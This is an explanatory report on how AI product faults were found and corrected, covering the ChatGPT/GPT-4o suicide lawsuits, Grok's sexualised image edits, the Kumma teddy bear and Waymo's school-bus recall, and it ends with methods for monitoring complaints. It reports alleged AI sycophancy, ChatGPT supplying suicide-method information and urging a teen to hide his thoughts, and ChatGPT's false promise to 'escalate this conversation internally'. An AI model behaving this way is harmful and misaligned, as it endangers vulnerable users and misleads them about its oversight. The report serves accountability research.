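Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the update. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and California later named a law after him. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and told it late that autumn that he found it calming to know he could end his life. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025 and later urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. They say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

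The alleged harm therefore began months before the April update, which cannot have contributed to his death. The parents blame OpenAI's original design of GPT-4o, including its memory of personal details, its human-like manner and its "heightened sycophancy".

The parents also blame two changes to OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT, which had originally refused to discuss self-harm. They allege that in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation, though also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, they say, the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". A flat refusal can leave a person in crisis without help, so the decision to keep talking isn't obviously reckless. Sycophancy matters here because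 it is harder to know whether the model could keep someone talking without also agreeing with them.

On 6 November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, and the other three allege that ChatGPT caused their delusions. According to Fortune (2025), the suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

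It is less clear when the alleged harms in these seven cases began. The lawyers' petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), describes all eight cases as involving "deaths and harms that arose in or after April 2025". That fits the date of Adam Raine's death but not the earlier harm his parents describe. For the other seven, the description doesn't show whether the harms arose during the five days of the update, at another time in April, or in later months. The petition blames GPT-4o's general design rather than the update specifically.

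If the plaintiffs are right, the rollback returned people to a product that was already dangerous. GPT-4o had been public for 346 days when OpenAI began releasing the update. The correction latency of about two days would then apply only to the sycophancy the update added, and the older fault would have lasted much longer.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the California cases, while Adam Raine's father opposed it. On 3 February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a single judge could take over. The San Francisco court would handle them all, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind the November suits. The families were still pursuing their cases there on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family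 Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 suits in the proceeding by then.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to halt the suit while a state court considers a case over his mother's death.

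After the court coordinated the 12 cases, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) observed that lawsuits over harm from AI had grown from isolated complaints into large-scale product litigation. The first eight California suits all claim both strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. If the courts decide that strict liability doesn't apply to a chatbot, the families may have to prove that OpenAI was negligent, which is usually harder.

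Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following one by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it set out to make users dependent. These allegations have not yet been proven, and they cover much more than GPT-4o.

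The suits may eventually reveal more about the April update than OpenAI's posts did. Lawyers for the first eight California cases expect to question at least 20 people from the company and to obtain terabytes of electronic records. Those records could answer questions Georgetown Law had raised about who approved the update, what the company knew about sycophancy beforehand and how the model scored on the company's internal tests.

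## Repeated partial fixes: Grok's image editing, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI corrected its April update with a single rollback. Eight months later, Elon Musk's companies used a series of narrow restrictions to try to stop their chatbot, Grok, from making sexualised pictures of real people, a much more harmful fault. After each restriction, people outside the companies reported that Grok could still make such pictures.

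Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok, which is built into his social network X. X users could send public requests to the Grok account, which posted its answers publicly, including any pictures. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to an Independent article reposted by Newswav. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes users flooding the account with requests to undress women and children in photos or put them in sexual poses. Musk took part early on by reposting generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

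In early January, X's safety team warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). PoliticsHome reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse images online, had found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January.

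### How many pictures Grok made

The larger of two published estimates comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures that Grok generated on X over 11 days from 29 December (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). With the help of AI, they labelled 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). That share of 4.6 million is about 3 million pictures, or 190 a minute. About 0.5% of the sample, or roughly 100 pictures, seemed to show children, which gives an estimate of 23,000 among all 4.6 million.

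The sample is large enough that the total has little sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The figure for children is based on far fewer pictures, so its interval is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Labelling is a bigger source of error, because someone has to decide what counts as sexualised and who looks under 18, and a larger sample doesn't make those judgements more accurate. The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million pictures in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The CCDH's figure of 65% also includes men and children. Its count for women alone was almost 2 million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

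Neither figure is a count of victims. The CCDH didn't assess whether people had consented to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, and one person may appear in many pictures. The estimates leave out the standalone Grok app, which doesn't share its pictures publicly. The CCDH's sample stops at about the time of X's first restriction, so it can't show how much any of the restrictions helped.

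### What each restriction left open

On 9 January the Grok account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). Subscribers might be more careful because X holds their names and card details, but they could still make the same pictures. TechSpot noted that people who didn't pay could use the standalone app. Outside the public replies, X had also left Grok's editing tools open to all users, according to *Elon Musk’s X Partially Restricts Grok’s Image Editing Amid Deepfake Controversy* (2026). The restriction probably meant fewer strangers saw each picture, which matters to the person in it, but it did little to stop anyone from making one.

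On 14 January, X went further and announced new restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). These applied to subscribers too. xAI also said it would block such images wherever making them is illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. Because the block depends on the user's location, it doesn't protect a woman in Britain from a user in a country where it doesn't apply.

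The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the new restriction wasn't working yet, and TechSpot cited reports that it was easy to bypass. X had promised only to restrict "the Grok account", and a week later Engadget wrote that the standalone app reportedly still undressed people in photos. Reuters found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users told it those people hadn't consented (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

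In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on Grok's platform. Some could have been old pictures that nobody had removed, so the report is weaker evidence that Grok was still making new ones.

### Grok on the common timeline

| Event | Date | Grok's image editing |
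|---|---|---|
| Release | 29 December 2025 | X offers the editing feature |
| First harm | Late December 2025 | Users start making sexualised pictures of real people |
| First report | By early January 2026 | X's safety team responds publicly to the misuse |
| Problem recognised | 5 January 2026 at the latest | Ofcom contacts X |
| Decision | By 9 January, then by 14 January | X chooses a paywall, then a block on some edits |
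| Fix live | 9 and 14 January | X announces that each restriction is in force |
| Exposure ended | Unknown | Outsiders report sexualised pictures after both restrictions |
| Public told | Early January | The pictures are already public, and X's safety team comments on them |

Detection took at most seven days from release, faster than for ByHeart or rofecoxib. But at the average rate in the CCDH's estimate, Grok would have made about 1.9 million sexualised pictures on X in seven days.

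Correction is harder to date, because each restriction gives a different answer.

| Restriction | Date | Days after 5 January | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Grok account makes pictures only for subscribers | 9 January | 4 | Subscribe, use the app, or use X's other editing tools |
| The Grok account refuses to put real people in revealing clothing | 14 January | 9 | Bypass the block or use the app |
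| xAI blocks such pictures by location | Announced 14 January | Unknown | Make them where no block applies |

Neither of X's restrictions ended the exposure, although its announcements suggested that correction took four days, or perhaps nine. If the pictures in the June report count as part of the same fault, it was still uncorrected after 158 days.

### Checking whether a patch worked

In a food recall, the company and officials carry out effectiveness checks, but reporters and researchers did the early checks on Grok. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had acted, but kept its investigation open. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers examined X, and Grok on X, using accounts Ofcom controlled (Ofcom's *Transparency notice*). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the announcement of this audit to 17 February, 34 days after the second restriction.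 Ofcom's October update doesn't include the researchers' findings on Grok's image editing.

A proper test of the January restrictions would try every route to the image tool, using free and paid accounts in several countries, and repeat each request many times because the answers vary. Even if Grok refused all 300 requests in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. The same statistical rule limits what small drug trials can show. The CCDH estimated that users had been getting about 270,000 sexualised pictures a day. If they kept asking as often, a 1% failure rate would still give them about 2,700 a day.

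xAI could run a much larger test than that, because it controls the system and can automate the requests. Outsiders have to use ordinary accounts, and X has threatened people who ask Grok for illegal pictures. British law limits them too. From 6 February 2026 it became illegal in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, as Ofcom (2026) explained. Testers can use photos of adults who agree to it, but possessing sexual images of children is a crime even if the images are artificial. So outsiders can't safely check for the worst failure.

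Ofcom also found that some users could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving that they were adults. X changed its system immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). This fault was separate from the one in Grok and easier to fix, but the case shows how useful an outside check can be, because Ofcom had told X exactly what was wrong.

### What the authorities did

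Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. Both had blocked Grok by the time Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January (Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*), and both lifted their blocks within a month. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later.

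Ofcom can fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. By 14 October, nine months into the case, Ofcom hadn't issued even a provisional finding. It had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, partly to speed it up, and hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. Some of the delay comes from making the process fair, because Ofcom has to let X respond before it makes a final decision. Still, the FDA got ByHeart to recall all its formula within four days of first recommending a recall.

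The UK's Online Safety Act covers only services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, although it was considering a case about age checks for pornography. The same day, the UK's data protection regulator began investigating how X and xAI had used personal data and whether they had built in adequate safeguards.

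The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission said it would examine whether X did this when it added Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to PPC Land, it is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying them. The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called it a critical test of the law. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week, and Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed new rules more than enforcement of its existing ones.

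### Could X have seen this coming?

X blamed users, and Musk said Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", Ars Technica reported. People who ask for these pictures are responsible for them, but Grok made the pictures and its account published them faster than any system could punish individual users.

A better defence of releasing a product and patching it later is that nobody can foresee every misuse of an image tool, and a fix to a hosted service reaches all its users at once.

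The hazard was known before the Grok scandal, even though the exact requests that get past a filter are hard to predict because users keep inventing new ones. Ofcom had already fined an AI nudification site, though for its weak age checks. X had also considered child abuse material in its risk reports to the EU. Vergnolle found that in one report X called it a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although Vergnolle argues that the law required it because Grok is either part of X or a closely related system. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

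British law already required X to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. Ofcom set out to determine, among other things, whether X had done so. X may not have expected millions of requests in under two weeks, but it could have foreseen that some people would use a photo editor to undress others. It announced a block on such edits only 16 days after the feature appeared, which suggests that it could have built one before release. The block let some of these edits through, but X could have tested it while few people had access.

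The second claim depends on how many ways people can reach the model. OpenAI's rollback worked quickly because it replaced one version of GPT-4o for everyone. Grok's users had at least three routes to its image tool, and X's restrictions covered the most visible one first. X and xAI could have switched off photo editing on all three until they had tested a fix. Many people who used the feature harmlessly would have lost it for a while, but the companies would have had much stronger grounds for saying they had stopped the harm. Even then, they could have deleted the pictures on their own services but not the copies people had saved or sent elsewhere.

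## AI inside physical products: a toy taken off sale and a robotaxi recalled by software

Companies that put AI into a toy or a car also have to follow product safety laws much older than chatbots. Two American cases from late 2025 show how differently those laws can work. In one, a company briefly stopped selling a talking teddy bear. In the other, a company recalled more than 3,000 driverless taxis without taking any off the road.

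### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy, a company based in Singapore. It has a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection, and a chatbot composes its replies. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and two other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report that the US consumer group PIRG published on 13 November. They bought a fourth toy but couldn't keep it online long enough to test it.

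Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. With that model, it told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes advising them to ask an adult. Owners could choose other models, and with one from the French company Mistral, Kumma explained step by step how to light a match.

When testers raised sex or drugs early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge the question or refer them to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, Kumma discussed sex explicitly and brought up practices that the testers hadn't mentioned. OpenAI had said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so FoloToy could have known of this hazard.

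The testers were adults looking for faults, and they acknowledged a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys' answers also varied between attempts. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say to a child, but not how often it said such things. In a statement published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, PIRG's R.J. Cross said many of the problems "could have been easily spotted" if toy companies had looked harder.

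OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models the day after PIRG's report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma and then suspended sales of all its products. It resumed sales later in November after what it called a "full week" of review and testing, which Futurism considered remarkably quick.

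Stopping sales protected only children who didn't yet have the bear. But FoloToy also said it had strengthened its safeguards and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system, so it could patch bears in people's homes without asking for them back. OpenAI's suspension should have cut those bears off from GPT-4o too, although their owners could have switched to another model.

On 12 December, 29 days after its first report, PIRG said that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. This is good evidence that FoloToy had changed something. But the company knew which questions PIRG had asked, so a test with new questions would have been more informative.

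### The model as an ingredient

Like the company that supplied ByHeart's milk powder, OpenAI was a supplier that could affect many products. At least three of the four toys PIRG bought seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models.

A milk powder supplier loses control of its product after delivery, but the supplier of a hosted AI model, such as OpenAI, can monitor how customers use the model, change it, or cut off a customer at any time. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations and gave developers tools to detect harmful content, though it was unclear whether toymakers had to use them. Even so, OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published its findings.

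A model also behaves differently in different products, because each toymaker adds its own instructions and filters. Another of the toys, Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, is unrelated to xAI's chatbot. It may use an OpenAI model, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, yet it refused to discuss certain topics even in long conversations. FoloToy was therefore probably responsible for part of Kumma's problem.

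OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies", but this dealt with only one customer. If GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long conversations, other companies' products built on it could have had the same fault. A milk supplier that finds bacteria in its powder has to consider every customer who bought it, and the second botulism outbreak showed what can happen when a customer list is incomplete.

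Tracing a fault from a model to the toys that use it would be difficult. PIRG couldn't establish exactly which models the other two toys used. When Kumma returned to sale, Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the site named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy may have changed the model between the two reports, whereas the batch code on a can of formula stays the same.

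OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, but it lets other companies put its models into toys for that age group. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, PIRG suggested in March 2026 that leading AI companies were still doing little to police how developers used their models.

### Must a toymaker report what its toy says?

Companies that make, distribute or sell consumer products in the US must report certain hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). This duty comes from section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, and the text published by GovInfo gives four grounds for a report:

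- The product breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard that the commission relies on.
- It breaks another rule, standard or ban that the commission enforces.
- It has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard.
- It creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The company must report "immediately", which the CPSC takes to mean within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. The agency advises companies to report when in doubt.

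The first two grounds work best for hazards a laboratory can measure, such as lead, which may not exceed 100 parts per million in a children's toy. In November 2025 the federal toy standard had no comparable limit on what a toy could say, so a company in FoloToy's position would have had to consider the other two grounds.

Those grounds depend on injury, which the Act defines as death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists fractures, concussions and cuts that need stitches among its examples of serious injury. Instructions for lighting a match could plausibly count as a hazard, because a small child who followed them could be burned. Sexual conversation would be much harder to count as one, unless "personal injury" includes psychological harm. A company might also argue that words aren't a product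 defect. Some bills would settle that question by treating chatbots as products.

It is safest for a toymaker to assume that dangerous instructions require a report to the CPSC and that sexual conversation might. FoloToy's public statement lists an internal audit and new safeguards but doesn't mention a report. FoloToy may still have made one, since the CPSC normally keeps these reports confidential unless it takes further action.

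It is even less clear whether OpenAI had to report. The Act covers component parts of consumer products, but its drafters did not have in mind a model running on a remote server. By contrast, the companies that supplied ByHeart's milk powder had their own duty to report dangerous ingredients to the FDA.

The CPSC also cannot order a recall at will. Murray and colleagues note that virtually all toy recalls are voluntary, and that the agency sometimes issues a public warning because a company has refused a recall.

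### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sometimes stopped and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its software was already designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, released in August, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off. As with OpenAI's April update, a change that had looked safe interacted badly with another part of the system.

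Most of the fleet received the new version in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus before the stop arm had retracted. A media report also showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta that day, close to children who were getting off. This report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only the Atlanta incident but describes earlier ones as likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

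Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and said there had been no collisions.

By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 passings. Five came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo declined, saying its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*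 (2025).

### How a software update becomes a recall

Under US vehicle law, a recall begins when a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that the manufacturer's product has a safety defect. The same rules apply whether a mechanic replaces a part or the company sends new software over the air. The manufacturer then has five working days to report to NHTSA how many vehicles are affected, what is wrong with them, how it found out and what the remedy is. NHTSA publishes the report. The manufacturer normally also has to notify owners, fix the vehicles free of charge and send NHTSA quarterly figures on how many it has fixed.

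Waymo owned every affected car and had already updated them all, so it reported the remedy as complete in its first filing and had no owners to notify. ByHeart, by comparison, had to rely on thousands of shops and families to find its cans.

The deadline, five working days from 2 December, was 9 December. Waymo's filing is dated 10 December, but *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's record, lists the report as received on 8 December, so Waymo probably met the deadline.

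The deadline is less strict than it sounds, because it normally starts when the company itself decides that a safety defect exists. Waymo made that decision 33 days after deciding to correct the software. A drug company has less room to wait, because its 15 days start when it learns of a case.

Waymo had patched its cars before it recalled them, so the recall didn't delay the patch. The recall added a public account of the cause, with dates, and a commitment to a specific remedy that NHTSA could later examine. OpenAI voluntarily published a similar account of its April update.

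NHTSA can also demand much more than it publishes. The day after Waymo decided on the recall, the agency sent it a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), requesting every related complaint and citation, video of each incident and details of every relevant software change since March 2020. If Waymo didn't answer fully, it risked a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million.

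The procedure also separates temporary fixes from permanent ones. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might drive into floodwater. By 20 April it had updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather, but NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy and told the company to describe the permanent one in an amended report. A similar record for Grok would have shown whether X considered its paywall a temporary or permanent fix.

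### Passings after the fix

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished updating its cars, one of them passed a school bus in Austin that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

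This was a different fault from the one in Waymo's filing, so the November update could have worked as described and still not have prevented it. A company that defines a defect narrowly can truthfully report that it has fixed every vehicle even though the hazard remains.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

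The update may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the query began about 50 weeks after the update. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout, and school holidays and changes in fleet size had no effect, an update that cut the weekly rate by 80% would still be followed by as many incidents as in ten weeks at the old rate (50 × 0.2), slightly more than in the nine weeks before it.

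Outsiders can't calculate the real rate because NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without being cited.

| Event | Kumma | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Unknown | Mid-September 2025, when most of the fleet gets the new software |
| First harm | Unknown | No known injury; first known passing on 22 September |
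| First report | By 13 November 2025 | 22 September, from Waymo's own monitoring |
| Problem recognised | By 14 November | October, by the 30th at the latest |
| Decision | 14 November, when OpenAI suspends FoloToy | 30 October, when Waymo chooses to correct the software |
| Fix live | Late November | 5 to 17 November |
| Exposure ended | By 12 December for the answers PIRG rechecked | Unknown; passings continue into 2026 |
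| Public told | 13 November, by PIRG | By 17 October in the media; 5 December by Waymo |

Waymo's detection latency, counted from the first known passing, was at most 38 days. Its correction latency was at least 18 days if the update removed the original fault, and much longer if the later passings count as the same problem. Kumma's detection latency is unknown because nobody has established when a child first heard such an answer.

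### Is "recall" the wrong word?

When Tesla recalled its driver-assistance software in February 2023, Elon Musk objected that calling an over-the-air update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". Many people do take "recall" to mean that a product must be returned. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* told readers that Waymo's recall would not take any cars off the road.

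This confusion could be dangerous because people who see many recalls that require no action from them may ignore one that does, such as a recall of formula in their kitchen. Unlike the FDA, which sorts food recalls into classes by severity, NHTSA has no such classes, although it has separate "do not drive" and "park outside" warnings for the most urgent cases.

But the law treats an update as a recall only if it corrects a safety defect. Waymo can improve its routes or its app without filing anything. NHTSA could also solve most of the problem by changing the label. It could call such a case a "safety defect corrected by software" and state at the top whether owners need to do anything, while keeping the public filing, the deadline and its power to reopen the case.

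The word "recall" can also make a company's response sound more official than it was. eNCA reported in a headline that Kumma was back on sale after a "recall", but FoloToy had paused sales and audited itself. A parent who read the headline might reasonably have assumed that a regulator had checked the bear.

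## Searching AI complaints and chat logs for signs of harm

PIRG's testers found Kumma's faults by asking it questions. Slower harms, such as a chatbot reinforcing someone's delusions for weeks, are more likely to show up in complaints and chat logs. Drug regulators have long searched similar reports for signs of harm, and several research groups have tried to adapt their methods to AI.

### What counts as the drug and the dose

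Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, propose equivalents of five drug safety practices for AI in healthcare. Hospitals would keep evaluating a system after approval, with new patients and at new sites. Anyone who came into contact with the system could report a suspected harm, and the reports would use standard terms. Investigators would then test whether the system had caused the harm, and doctors and patients would get a list of known problems. The paper presents no data. Monitoring is easier to start in hospitals than among the public, because a hospital knows which system it bought and which patients it used it on.

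Balendran and colleagues want each report to include the system's version. A rofecoxib tablet from 2003 was the same drug as one from 1999, but a chatbot company may change its model, system prompt or filters every week, and may give two users different versions on the same day. Suppose a chatbot attracts 100 complaints a year about one harm and the company releases a new version every week. Each version would get about two complaints, too few for the signal rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed for drugs, which requires at least three. Analysts could pool every version built on the same model, but then months of ordinary complaints would dilute the complaints about a fault that lasted five days, like OpenAI's April update. It would be better to record the exact version with each report and let analysts group versions in several ways. Users normally can't tell which version they have,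 so the company's software would have to add it to the report.

A chatbot's dose could be measured by the number of messages, the hours of use or the length of a single conversation. Conversation length may matter most, since OpenAI has said its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But people who feel worse may talk to a chatbot more, so heavy users could be in poorer health even if the chatbot does them no harm.

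Independent user counts are also harder to get for chatbots than for drugs. Prescription and insurance records show how many people take a drug without relying on its maker, but the best counts of chatbot users come from the company. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for example, uses aggregated data on individual plans and leaves out workplace accounts.

### Who would send the reports

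In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026), Dai, Raji and colleagues propose that people affected by an AI system report problems to an administrator, who combines the reports over time and acts on certain patterns. They knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

Complaints need to be searched for patterns as well as collected. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank involved, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or new law that had come from patterns in those complaints. By contrast, the officials who run VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, look for reactions that people report unusually often.

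Social media users drew attention to the problem with ChatGPT's April update because its replies were funny or shocking enough to share. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of using ChatGPT, but OpenAI had no quick fix for this problem. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the problem was more complex, and partly because separate personal stories put less pressure on a company than thousands of people sharing the same complaint.

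A search of Reddit might have revealed a related pattern earlier. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 by topic, and looked for changes in how often each topic came up around 12 model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Their monitoring method would have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the April 2025 update.

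The method is promising, but the researchers tested it after they knew what had happened, and a live system would also raise false alarms. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and more posts about it may only mean that people had become more willing to discuss it.

Some people try to report a problem to the chatbot itself. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks asked it to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally". Adler lists this among ChatGPT's false promises. He also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, though this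 doesn't show that anyone at the company saw a flag at the time.

A company that collects its own reports knows when it changed the product and can fix the problems it finds, but it can also ignore or hide them. An outside body can publish its findings, but it is limited to what the reports contain and may run out of money.

### A test that flags a group as reports arrive

An analyst who repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use sequential tests, which account for repeated checking. Their method flags a group if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the system's users, where β is a threshold the analyst chooses.

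One version of the test works like betting. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from that group:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(X − βμ₀)]

Here X is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, μ₀ is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users, β is 2 and λ is 1. Each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.9, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 10% of reports, twice its share of users, the stake stays the same on average (0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1). If the group sends half of the reports, the stake typically passes 290 after about 22 reports.

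The threshold of 290 is the number of groups (29) divided by the accepted chance of ever wrongly flagging any group (10%). The real method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set to 2 and 29 groups defined by age and sex, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Studies confirmed only later that young men were most at risk. But the researchers searched only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so someone would already have had to suspect that reaction.

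They also simulated complaints from mortgage applicants rejected by three large US lenders. Here the test covered 115 groups, and some of the complaints were unjustified. With β at 1.2, it needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag a group, depending on who complained. Raising β to 1.8 made a flag more convincing, but the test then needed 4,629 to more than 16,000 reports.

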